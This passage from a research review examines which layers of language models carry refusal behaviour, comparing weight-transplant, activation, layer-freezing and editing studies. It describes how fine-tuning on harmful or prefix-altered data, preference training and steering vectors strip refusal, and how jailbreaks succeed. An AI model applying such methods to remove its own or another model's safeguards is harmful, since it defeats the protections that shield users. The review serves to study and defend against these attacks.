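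Orgad and colleagues also found that the Qwen base models already refuse some harmful requests, so these models are poor examples of what pretraining alone produces.

Formatting also complicates comparisons of activations. An aligned model normally receives prompts in a chat template, while a base model receives plain text. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) warns that simply subtracting one model's activations from the other's therefore mixes the effect of alignment with that of the template. Comparing weights avoids this problem because they do not depend on the prompt.

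### How far each layer's weights move

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The relative change in layer i is

ε(i) = average over the tensors in layer i of ‖W_tuned − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖

where a tensor is a weight matrix or a smaller set of normalisation weights, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The table gives the results in percent.

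| Model | Layers | Range across layers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.4–1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 1–2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1–2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4–5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 4–5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 4–8 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 10–12 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 12–17 | 15.6 |

The amount of change varies far more between models than between layers of the same model. The mean change in Llama-3.2-1B is 26 times that in Mistral, but within a model the most-changed layer changes only about two or three times as much as the least-changed one, and often less. The exact figures are uncertain because Wang gives a different mean for Mistral, 1.6%, elsewhere in the paper.

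Post-training changed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B by 4–5%, so there is no sign of a band of middle layers that changed much more than the rest. The band that Li and colleagues reported in the closely related Llama-3-8B could still be real, because the size of a change does not show its effect on refusal. These measurements also cover all of post-training, so changes from other training data could hide an uneven change from safety data.

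In two models, the amount of change varied somewhat with depth, but the pattern differed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first and last layers changed most. In Gemma-2-2B, the relative change was largest in the middle layers and smallest in the late ones. But when Wang measured the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, Gemma's late layers had changed most. These results are hard to reconcile, because a large change in a matrix's direction requires a large relative change. Wang also used the cosine measure to test whether layers with larger gradients change more, and found almost no correlation (−0.12). The gradients came from only 12 ordinary texts, so they may not resemble those of Gemma's actual training.

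*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating preference training by comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage. It counts how many weights changed, not how far they moved. Direct preference optimisation left 81% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model unchanged, and the figure ranged from 68.5% to 96% across all the reinforcement learning and preference methods. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In the two models examined by layer, the share of weights changed by preference training and reinforcement learning was similar across nearly all layers and types of matrix, except for the normalisation weights, which hardly changed.

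Rounding may explain part of this. The models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, the available values are about 0.0001 apart, so smaller updates can disappear when developers save the model. Normalisation weights are usually larger, so their available values are farther apart, which would explain why they seem not to change. A weight that looks unchanged may therefore have changed too little to survive rounding, and counting the changed weights in each layer could miss real differences in how much the layers changed.

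In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters, using general, coding, mathematics and language-task data. Weight changes were larger towards the upper layers, but the changes that correlated best with improved performance were about 60% of the way up. By contrast, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found in a layer-freezing experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that training the bottom layers helped alignment. Neither result concerns safety data specifically.

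### The amount of data and the shape of the matrices

Harada and colleagues also trained some models on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000. The extra data only slightly shifted the models' positions on a map of how they assign probabilities to text. This suggests that the amount of data may matter less than one might expect, but the map describes the models' outputs and doesn't show how weight changes are distributed across layers.

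Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training on text that resembles what the model already produces. If they are right, a few thousand refusals in an unfamiliar style could change more weights than a much larger set of refusals that read like the model's own writing. However, they found that the changes were spread evenly over the layers, so the style of the refusals would affect how many weights change within each layer rather than which layers change.

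None of these experiments varied the number or variety of safety examples, so they do not test the explanation based on safety data. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on the same number of refusal examples, covering one, five or fifty topics, and compare the weight changes and the effect of undoing them layer by layer.

The evidence on matrix shapes is also indirect. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 have the same number of layers and matrices of the same shapes, but Llama's weights moved about seven times as far as Mistral's in Wang's main figures. So shape doesn't determine how much the weights change, though it might still affect where they change.

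Mukherjee and colleagues found that weight updates used over 99% of the available rank on average. Rounding each entry separately can turn a low-rank update into a nearly full-rank one, so the high rank may not come from training itself. Wang similarly found that the weight differences in three Qwen models were not low-rank, but the test was strict, requiring the retained directions to hold 99.75% of the energy. An update could fail that test even if a few directions held most of its energy and nearly all of its effect on refusal.

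Researchers could test whether shape matters by applying the same safety training to models that differ only in the number of key/value heads. If a narrow v_proj limits what a layer can store, the models with fewer of these heads should rely more on other matrices for refusal.

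## Do different measurements find the same layers in different models?

If certain depths do the same job in every transformer, researchers should find refusal at similar depths in different models. This is hard to check because each team has used its own measurement. Li and colleagues scaled weights and counted over-refusals. Others have copied weights between models, switched layers off, or looked for the layer where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart.

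### Copying refusal into an unaligned model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used weight transplantation, copying weights from an aligned model into an unaligned one and counting the harmful requests that the resulting hybrid refused. They did this with two pairs of models:

- In the Qwen-based pair, the unaligned model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the aligned one is RealSafe-R1-7B, a version with further safety training on about 15,000 examples. Both have 28 layers and are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.
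- In the Llama pair, the unaligned model is Llama-3.1-8B, which has only had pretraining. The aligned one, saferlhf_ultra_sft, is a safety-tuned descendant of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both have 32 layers.

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, that pair each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered, 30 from each set, so a hybrid's score measures how much of the difference between the two models comes from the copied weights. They inspected all the replies by hand, which avoids the problems of phrase matching. For the Qwen-based pair, they repeated the main tests with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

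### MLP weights carry more refusal, but there are more of them

In the larger test, copying all the MLP matrices produced 61 refusals out of 100, and copying all the attention matrices produced 8. Copying the MLP matrices also did better in all six smaller tests, by a factor of at least 2.7.

However, the MLPs contain far more weights than the attention matrices. Based on the published dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, which the Qwen-based pair shares, the attention matrices in all 28 layers hold about 820 million weights, and the MLP matrices in four layers hold about 815 million. Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, so their results can be used to compare the two at nearly equal size. The table gives the number of refusals for the Qwen-based pair.

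| Prompts | All attention matrices | Average four-layer MLP block | Best four-layer MLP block | All MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 5 | 3.6 | 7 | 19 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 17 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 27 |
| Larger test (100) | 8 | About 8 | 13 | 61 |

Weight for weight, attention did about as well as an average MLP block. Results for the Llama pair look similar. Its attention matrices hold roughly as many weights as two MLP blocks, and copying them produced 5, 0 and 0 refusals on the three sets, compared with 4, 1 and 2 for the two blocks that Zong and colleagues selected first. So the MLPs together contribute more to refusal, but perhaps only because they make up most of the model. The comparison is imperfect because the attention weights were spread over every layer, while each MLP block covered only four.

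Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, also found that MLPs matter more than attention, in models that accept images as well as text. In layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision-8B, disabling the MLPs let through many more attacks than disabling attention did. Their two interventions were also unequal, because they removed the MLPs' output entirely but only made each token attend equally to all the others, so attention still added averaged content to the residual stream.

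In the Qwen-based pair, the aligned MLP weights also increased over-refusal. The hybrid with all the aligned MLPs refused 33 of the 100 harmless prompts, and the one with aligned attention refused 2. Zong and colleagues chose the harmless prompts by a similar rule, presumably keeping those that only the aligned model refused, so these are not ordinary over-refusal rates. If that was the rule, the MLPs transferred 61% of the difference in correct refusals but only 33% of the difference in mistaken ones.

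### The block at layers 8 to 11

The next table shows the number of refusals, out of 30, after copying one MLP block at a time.

| Layers copied | Qwen-based: TwinPrompt | Qwen-based: SGXSTest | Qwen-based: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **8–11** | **7** | **3** | **10** | **2** | **0** | **1** |
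| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 28–31 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zong and colleagues then ran a greedy search, which starts with the unaligned model and repeatedly adds whichever remaining block raises refusals most. All six searches, one for each combination of pair and prompt set, added layers 8 to 11 first. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in these layers in both models.

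On SGXSTest, though, refusal counts do not single out that block. Five blocks tie at 3 in the Qwen-based pair, and all eight tie at zero in the Llama pair. The search breaks ties by counting acceptable safe answers, meaning replies that give no useful harmful information but do not explicitly refuse. The first choice on SGXSTest therefore depends entirely on this second count, which could include vague or irrelevant replies.

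In the other four searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next-best block by a single refusal. Zong and colleagues generated replies with some randomness (a sampling temperature of 0.6), so the same hybrid can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. They also tested over-refusal on OR-Bench while adding blocks in each of the three orders found for the Qwen-based pair. Once all seven blocks are in place, the three hybrids are identical, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the 30 harmless prompts.

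Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the agreement. If every block were equally likely to come first, the same block would do so in all four untied searches only about once in 450 attempts. Layers 8 to 11 also came first in the larger test, with 13 refusals compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. They probably have a small advantage, but it is too small to justify calling them the place where refusal is stored. The claim that layer 8 stands out within the block is weaker, because layer 8 leads the next-best single layer by only one refusal on each set, and Zong and colleagues report this lead only for the Qwen-based pair.

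Even 13 refusals may overstate the effect. Zong and colleagues selected prompts for the larger test that the unaligned model had answered, but it might refuse a few on a second attempt, which they don't report. Copying the first five layers, the middle five or the last five, with attention included, produced 8 refusals each time, and copying the weakest MLP block produced 4. If the unaligned model would refuse about 5 of these prompts anyway, layers 8 to 11 add about 8 refusals rather than 13.

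### Why adding aligned blocks can lower refusal

The greedy search also shows how blocks combine. In the larger test, it added layers 8–11, 16–19, 20–23, 24–27, 4–7, 12–15 and 0–3, in that order.

| Blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |
| Harmless prompts refused (of 100) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 33 |

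Adding the last block lowered correct refusals from 64 to 61 and raised mistaken refusals from 23 to 33. Refusals also fell at some point in five of the six smaller searches. Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that blocks interact, so an aligned block can help in one combination and hurt in another.

The search method could produce some of these falls. At the sixth step, it tries two hybrids and keeps the one with the higher count, which is more likely to have been raised by chance. At the seventh, only one hybrid is left to try, so its count gets no similar boost. This could easily account for a fall from 64 to 61. The falls from 24 to 19 out of 30 on TwinPrompt and from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest in the Llama pair are harder to explain this way.

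The Llama pair on TwinPrompt gives better evidence that blocks interact. The search left layers 20 to 23 until last because they seemed to contribute nothing, and copying them alone produced no refusals. But adding them to the other seven blocks raised refusals from 12 to 21, even though the eight blocks copied one at a time produced only 3 refusals in total. A layer that has no effect alone may therefore matter a great deal once the rest of the aligned MLPs are present, and ranking blocks individually can miss it.

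Contiguous blocks of layers may also be the wrong unit. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of all neurons. These neurons had consistent effects across different sets of harmful prompts. If the important neurons are scattered across many layers, copying four adjacent layers will transfer only some of them, along with many irrelevant weights.

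### The two pairs disagree about which half matters

Zong and colleagues also copied the lower or upper half of each model's layers, including both attention and MLPs. These are the refusal counts:

| Prompts | Qwen-based, lower half | Qwen-based, upper half | Llama, lower half | Llama, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 8 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 11 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
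| Larger test (100) | 24 | 44 | – | – |

In the Qwen-based pair, the upper half contributed more to refusal, clearly on AdvBench and in the larger test. In the Llama pair, nearly all of the refusal came from the lower half. This difference is much larger than any between single blocks, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that both models concentrate refusal in the same place. Although layers 8 to 11 are in the lower half of the Qwen-based model, the next three blocks the search added in the larger test were all in the upper half.

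The Llama results agree with Li and colleagues' transplants in the closely related Llama-3-8B, where the upper half brought no refusal. They also help answer whether the lower half is enough, which Li and colleagues left open. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lower half produced 18 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, so it can transfer much of the refusal, but not all.

The two Llama models differ in general instruction training as well as safety training, because the aligned model descends from the instruct version and the unaligned one is a raw pretrained model. Copying the lower half of the aligned model into the unaligned one might therefore produce refusals only because it supplies the assistant behaviour that refusal requires. The Qwen-based pair is a cleaner comparison, since its unaligned model already answers questions and the two models differ mainly in safety training.

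The pairs also differ in architecture, safety data and whether the model reasons before answering. Two pairs are too few to tell which difference reversed the result. A useful test would be to instruction-tune Llama-3.1-8B without safety data, then add safety training and compare the versions before and after that step. If the upper half then carried more refusal, the pair's unusual ancestry would be the likely explanation.

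### The depth at which prompts are easiest to tell apart

Measurements of activations mostly point to later layers. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, studied why a personality or role assigned in the system prompt, such as "bold" or "librarian", can change whether a model refuses. To choose a layer to study, Cao recorded the activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts and calculated for each layer

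separation = ‖average harmful activation − average harmless activation‖ / average length of an activation

If the two averages are 6 units apart and a typical activation is 10 units long, the separation is 0.6. Dividing by the length matters because activations can be much longer in some layers than in others.

The separation was greatest at layer 17 in Llama-3.2-3B (61% of the way up) and at layer 23 in both Qwen3.5-4B (72%) and Gemma-4-E2B (66%). The peaks are flat. In the Llama model, for example, layers 16 to 19 and layer 21 were all within 5% of the maximum. Cao therefore describes a middle-to-late region rather than a special layer.

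Fu and colleagues used three measures of how well harmful and benign activations form separate groups in LLaVA-OneVision. All three rose sharply around layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined.

Both peaks could partly reflect differences between datasets. Cao took harmful prompts from WildGuard and harmless ones from SafeRLHF. Fu and colleagues compared jailbreaks with questions from a general test of visual understanding. The separation would include differences in length, style and topic, a problem that also affects the classifiers of Zhou, Yu and colleagues.

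Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, largely avoided this problem by taking all their prompts from one set of risky questions about technology and sorting them by whether the model gave a harmful reply. Their measurement therefore concerns whether the model is about to reply harmfully rather than which dataset a prompt came from. At each layer, they used sparse autoencoders to find features at the prompt's last token that predicted a harmful reply, and others that predicted a harmless one.

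For English prompts, the features that predicted harmful replies were most informative at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 40 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-it. The features that predicted harmless replies were most informative at layers 23, 25 and 38, respectively. In all three models, the early layers contained almost no predictive information.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also translated the questions into seven other languages, and the peaks moved. In Llama, the features that predicted harmless replies peaked at layer 14 for Vietnamese but at layer 31 for Hindi and Chinese. These peaks are more than half the model's depth apart, even though the model, measure and questions were the same. Either the layers that determine whether Llama refuses are at very different depths in different languages, or the peak is a poor guide to where those layers are.

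### Comparing the located layers

The table combines these results with the earlier ones. Depth is the layer's number, counting from zero, divided by the model's total number of layers. The depths for the two vision-language models are based on assumed totals of 28 and 36 layers, which fit the highest layers that Fu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Source | Measure | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
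| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Li and colleagues | Over-refusal after scaling weights | 6–12 | 19–38% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Li and colleagues | Over-refusal after scaling weights | 6–14 | 19–44% |
| gemma-2b-it | Li and colleagues | Over-refusal after scaling weights | 6–11 | 33–61% |
| Phi-3-mini | Li and colleagues | Over-refusal after scaling weights | 11–15 | 34–47% |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | Zong and colleagues | Refusal after copying MLP weights | 8–11 | 29–39% |
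| saferlhf_ultra_sft | Zong and colleagues | Refusal after copying MLP weights | 8–11 | 25–34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fu and colleagues | Successful attacks after blocking layers | 12–14 | 43–50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Fu and colleagues | Successful attacks after blocking layers | 16–18 | 44–50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | Fu and colleagues | Separation of activations | 17 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cao | Separation of activations | 17 | 61% |
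| Qwen3.5-4B | Cao | Separation of activations | 23 | 72% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Cao | Separation of activations | 23 | 66% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Zhou, Yu and colleagues | Draft words of refusal or acceptance | 16–24 | 50–75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Features that predict the reply (English) | 19 and 23 | 59% and 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Features that predict the reply (English) | 21 and 25 | 75% and 89% |
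| Gemma-2-9B-it | Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Features that predict the reply (English) | 40 and 38 | 95% and 90% |

The layers found vary more with the measurement than with the model. Experiments that change weights find mainly layers in the second quarter of the model, those that block layers find ones just below the middle, and most measurements of activations find layers in the upper half.

Results from different methods agree best in the Llama family. Li and colleagues' band for Llama-3-8B contains all of layers 8 to 11, the block that Zong and colleagues' searches chose first in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the only one of the eight blocks that lies entirely inside the band. But copying this block alone produced at most 2 refusals out of 30, so the agreement is about a very small effect.

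Zong and colleagues stress that the same layers, 8 to 11, came first in both of their pairs. Their models have 28 and 32 layers, so these layers also sit at nearly the same fraction of the depth. Researchers would need pairs with very different numbers of layers, such as 16 and 80, to tell whether the layer number or the fraction matters.

Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the exact ranges that Li and colleagues published for four models. They repeated the analysis of activations on the same models with ten datasets and confirmed that harmful and ordinary prompts begin to separate in a consistent set of layers. The discrepancy arose in the next step, which sets the exact edges of each range. Their over-refusal results, scored with a GPT-4-based judge, differed from the published ones, and three different datasets did not lead to a unique range.

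The choice of prompts also affects searches for individual weights. When Li, Su and colleagues used datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs, the scoring method from Wei and colleagues selected more similar weights for datasets with more similar content (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). The greedy searches also depended on the prompts after their first choice. In the Qwen-based pair, layers 4 to 7 came third with TwinPrompt, fifth with AdvBench and last with SGXSTest. Two teams could therefore disagree about the same model only because they used different harmful prompts.

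The blocking results are not sharply localised either. Fu and colleagues tested their own defence, which removes harmful directions from MLP activations, at different depths. When they applied it to the early, middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 12.1%, 11.5% and 13.8% of attacks succeeded, respectively. In LLaVA-OneVision the figures were 26.8%, 21.7% and 23.8%. The middle layers were best in both models, but in Qwen the early layers did almost as well.

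### Do the important weights come before the clearest signal?

The table suggests that weights in the second quarter of the model start the refusal, and that the result is easiest to read in later layers. But we should expect some delay even if the layers in between do nothing special, because the residual stream adds up the layers' outputs.

Suppose that layers 8 to 11 each push the average harmful and harmless activations 1 unit further apart, and layers 12 to 17 each add 0.5. The distance is then 4 units after layer 11 and 7 after layer 17. If a typical activation is 10 units long through layer 17 and grows to 20 by the last layer, Cao's measure is 0.4 at layer 11, 0.7 at layer 17 and 0.35 at the last layer. It peaks at layer 17, even though each of layers 8 to 11 separates the prompts twice as much as each of layers 12 to 17.

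Most comparisons in the table also involve different models. Only two models have both kinds of measurement, and their results differ. In Llama-2-7b-chat, scaling weights identifies layers 6 to 14, and draft words of refusal appear later, around layers 16 to 24. This delay fits the account, but Li and colleagues never searched above layer 17. In LLaVA-OneVision there is no delay, since blocking layers has its greatest effect at layers 16 to 18 and the activations separate best at layer 17.

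Cao's training experiment shows that changing weights at or below the peak layer is enough to affect refusal. Cao trained adapters to keep the activations at that layer steady when the system prompt assigned a trait. The training error depended only on those activations, so training could change weights only at or below that layer. In Gemma-4-E2B, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 77% to 92%, while over-refusal fell from 25% to 24%. Cao did not repeat the training at other layers, so the result does not show that weights below the peak matter more than those above it.

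The Qwen-based transplants are evidence against the account. In the larger test, copying the upper half of the model transferred almost twice as much refusal as copying the lower half, so many of the weights that produce refusal must lie above the middle.

The existing data therefore can't establish the order. Researchers would need to apply both kinds of measurement to the same pair of models with the same prompts. They could copy each layer in turn, alone and together with the rest of the aligned layers, and calculate the separation at every layer. If the layers that transferred refusal consistently came before those where the separation *increased* fastest, that would be evidence of a real delay rather than accumulation.

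### Reasoning models, larger models and mixtures of experts

The Qwen-based pair provides some evidence about reasoning models, but it is one pair with 7 billion parameters. Reasoning may also affect what these measurements mean. Cao, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar, recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. A model that thinks first might not decide whether to refuse until hundreds of tokens later, so a measurement at the end of the prompt could miss the decision. (Cao turned reasoning off for the models that have it.)

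Every model in the table has fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the table can't show whether the located layers are in different positions in larger models. Zhou, Yu and colleagues' classifiers covered models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the classifiers succeed from the first few layers onwards, so they don't identify a range of layers responsible for refusal.

The table also contains no mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Refusal could therefore depend on a few experts within a layer as well as on the layer itself.

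Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this in three open models. They added a vector to the activations to suppress refusal, first for a whole layer and then for individual experts. Steering experts at the same location recovered only 54% of the whole-layer effect on average, and the gap widened when the system prompt mentioned safety. Looking at which experts the router favoured also gave a different picture of refusal than steering did. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly over the architecture and does not depend on a single mechanism.

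Even so, some experts may matter enough to be worth training separately. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a defence that trains "safety-critical" experts to refuse and adjusts the router so that jailbreak prompts go to mostly the same experts as harmful prompts the model already refuses. If refusal depends on the route as well as the weights, copying or freezing an expert would preserve refusal only when the router still sends harmful requests to it.

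## Does knowing where safety is stored tell an editor which layers to change?

An editor who knows which layers refusal depends on could protect those layers during fine-tuning, or change them to make the model refuse more or less often. Both plans assume that the best place to intervene is where the behaviour is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts rather than safety behaviour, and found that it did not hold.

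### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase and colleagues used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each fact is a prompt such as "Paris is located in", which the model completes correctly. To find where the model stores a fact, they used causal tracing, a method from earlier work on fact editing:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the probability of the right answer.
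2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject ("Paris"), which lowers that probability.
3. Run the noised prompt again, but restore the original MLP outputs in five adjacent layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 for the clean prompt and 0.001 for the noised one. If restoring layers 4 to 8 raised the noised probability to 0.462, those layers would have a tracing effect of 0.5, because restoring them recovered half of the probability that the noise removed.

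They then edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one layer's down_proj matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tried this at nine layers. An edit's score is the rise in the probability of the false answer, divided by the largest rise possible.

Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

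Those two percentages are less informative than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. The choice of layer probably mattered mainly because editing the last layer failed, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held in harder conditions. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

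Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. Tracing finds the layers the model uses, but an editor can use any layer where a change would alter the output, and there may be far more of those.

The result does not transfer directly to safety. ROME's usual layer came from tracing results averaged over many facts, and edits there worked well. Tracing failed to predict the best layer for each individual fact. People who edit safety use one location for a general behaviour, which is closer to the averaged case. Still, the experiment shows that a successful edit at a located layer is weak evidence that the behaviour is stored there, since the same edit might have worked at other layers. Each safety method therefore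 needs to be compared with the same edit at other layers.

### Freezing the safety layers

Li and colleagues propose Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes the band of safety layers they found by scaling weights and trains the other layers. They fine-tuned their four chat models on 1,000 harmless examples, mostly finance questions and general conversation, then counted how many of 520 harmful AdvBench questions each model answered.

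The share of harmful questions answered rose on average by 25.53 percentage points with nothing frozen and by 3.51 points with the safety layers frozen. The next table gives the share for each model in percent, along with three controls. One control freezes all the layers below the band, another freezes all the layers above it, and the third freezes the scattered weights that Wei and colleagues' method ranks as most important to safety.

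| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Layers below frozen | Layers above frozen | Scattered weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 | 38.5 |

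The number of frozen layers can't explain this pattern. In Llama-3, freezing the 19 layers above the band protected refusal far less than freezing the 7 layers inside it. In Gemma, which has 18 layers, the band is the middle six. Freezing those six nearly prevented the damage, while freezing the six below or the six above did not help at all.

Li and colleagues also froze the same proportion of the model when they froze scattered weights as they did in SPPFT. That proportion is large. Seven of Llama-3's 32 layers hold about a fifth of the weights in its layers, whereas Wei and colleagues' safety-critical part was about 3%, so most of the frozen weights probably had little to do with refusal. Freezing scattered weights also protects less than it seems to, because the unfrozen weights in a matrix can still change what it computes, whereas a frozen layer always gives the same output for the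 same input.

Both Llama models answered a larger share of harmful questions when their lowest layers were frozen than when none were. For Llama-2, the share was 33.7% rather than 10.6%. Perhaps the remaining layers, including the safety layers, had to change more to fit the new data, which would make freezing the wrong layers riskier than freezing none.

Freezing a band of layers might also protect refusal by preventing the model from learning much. Li and colleagues checked this with Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a reply reproduces in order. SPPFT scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning for three of the four models and lower for Llama-2 (0.248 compared with 0.270), so the models did learn the new task. But the table for models with layers frozen above or below the band gives only harmfulness, so we don't know whether those models learned the task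 equally well.

These are the strongest results in favour of using location, but they support the band's approximate position, not its exact edges. The comparison covers only three positions in each model, so a band of the same length starting two layers lower might protect refusal just as well. This matters because Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the published edges.

### When the fine-tuning data is harmful

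SPPFT also worked when Li and colleagues trained models on harmless questions whose answers all began with "Sure, the answer is". This training changes the first words of the reply, where these models normally refuse. The share of harmful questions the models answered rose by an average of 58.03 percentage points with no layers frozen, but by only 2.84 points with the safety layers frozen.

Training on harmful examples is a harder test. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions answered after training on 1,000 ordinary examples plus some harmful ones.

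| Harmful examples added | Llama-2, nothing frozen | Llama-2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 90.7 | 23.3 |
| 200 | 93.5 | 68.3 | 98.8 | 78.8 |

With 50 harmful examples, freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage. With 200, which Li and colleagues call 20% harmful data, Llama-2 answered 68.3% of harmful questions even though its safety layers had not changed. With Lisa, a competing defence that limits how far the weights drift during fine-tuning, it answered 80.3%.

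So intact safety layers do not guarantee refusal. Training can make the layers above them stop responding to a warning signal, or make the layers below stop producing the input that triggers it. Hase and colleagues describe this kind of overriding for facts. It also fits Guo and colleagues' account of refusal as a separate, late computation.

Freezing the safety layers also helped when Li and colleagues used preference training to make the models favour harmful answers. Llama-3 answered 41.6% of harmful questions after this training, and 10.8% when its safety layers were frozen during it. Someone who wants to remove refusal can unfreeze the layers, so the method mainly helps people who fine-tune in good faith and companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data.

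### Editing early layers to resist jailbreaks

Strengthening refusal by changing weights is a different task from protecting it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called LED, which selects layers in three steps.

First, they look for safety layers by removing consecutive layers, up to half of the total, and giving the shortened model a harmful prompt. If it gives a harmful answer, every removed layer is a candidate. The layers that are candidates for the most prompts become the safety layers, which are layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. Layer 6 of Llama-2 also belongs to the band that Li and colleagues found.

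Second, they add layers 13 to 15 in both models. They choose these middle layers because the deletion test suggests that the layers contribute little to refusal, and they want to involve more of the network in the defence. As a result, the localisation step did not select half of the layers they edit in Llama-2.

Third, they find "toxic layers", where a jailbreak has taken effect. They convert the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities, then divide the probability of the harmful reply's token by that of the most likely token. In their example, a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, so its score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. They call a layer toxic if its average score is above 0.5, so the layer in the example would count as toxic even though its most likely word is a refusal. The toxic layers are 29 to 31 in both models.

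LED trains the early and middle layers, not the toxic layers, until the stream at layers 29, 30 and 31 decodes to a safe answer. In Mistral-7B, this reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak methods from 97% to 11.3%. In Llama-2, no attack succeeded more than 0.9% of the time. Helpfulness fell slightly on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 7.26 to 7.08 for Mistral and from 6.55 to 6.48 for Llama-2. However, MT-Bench isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

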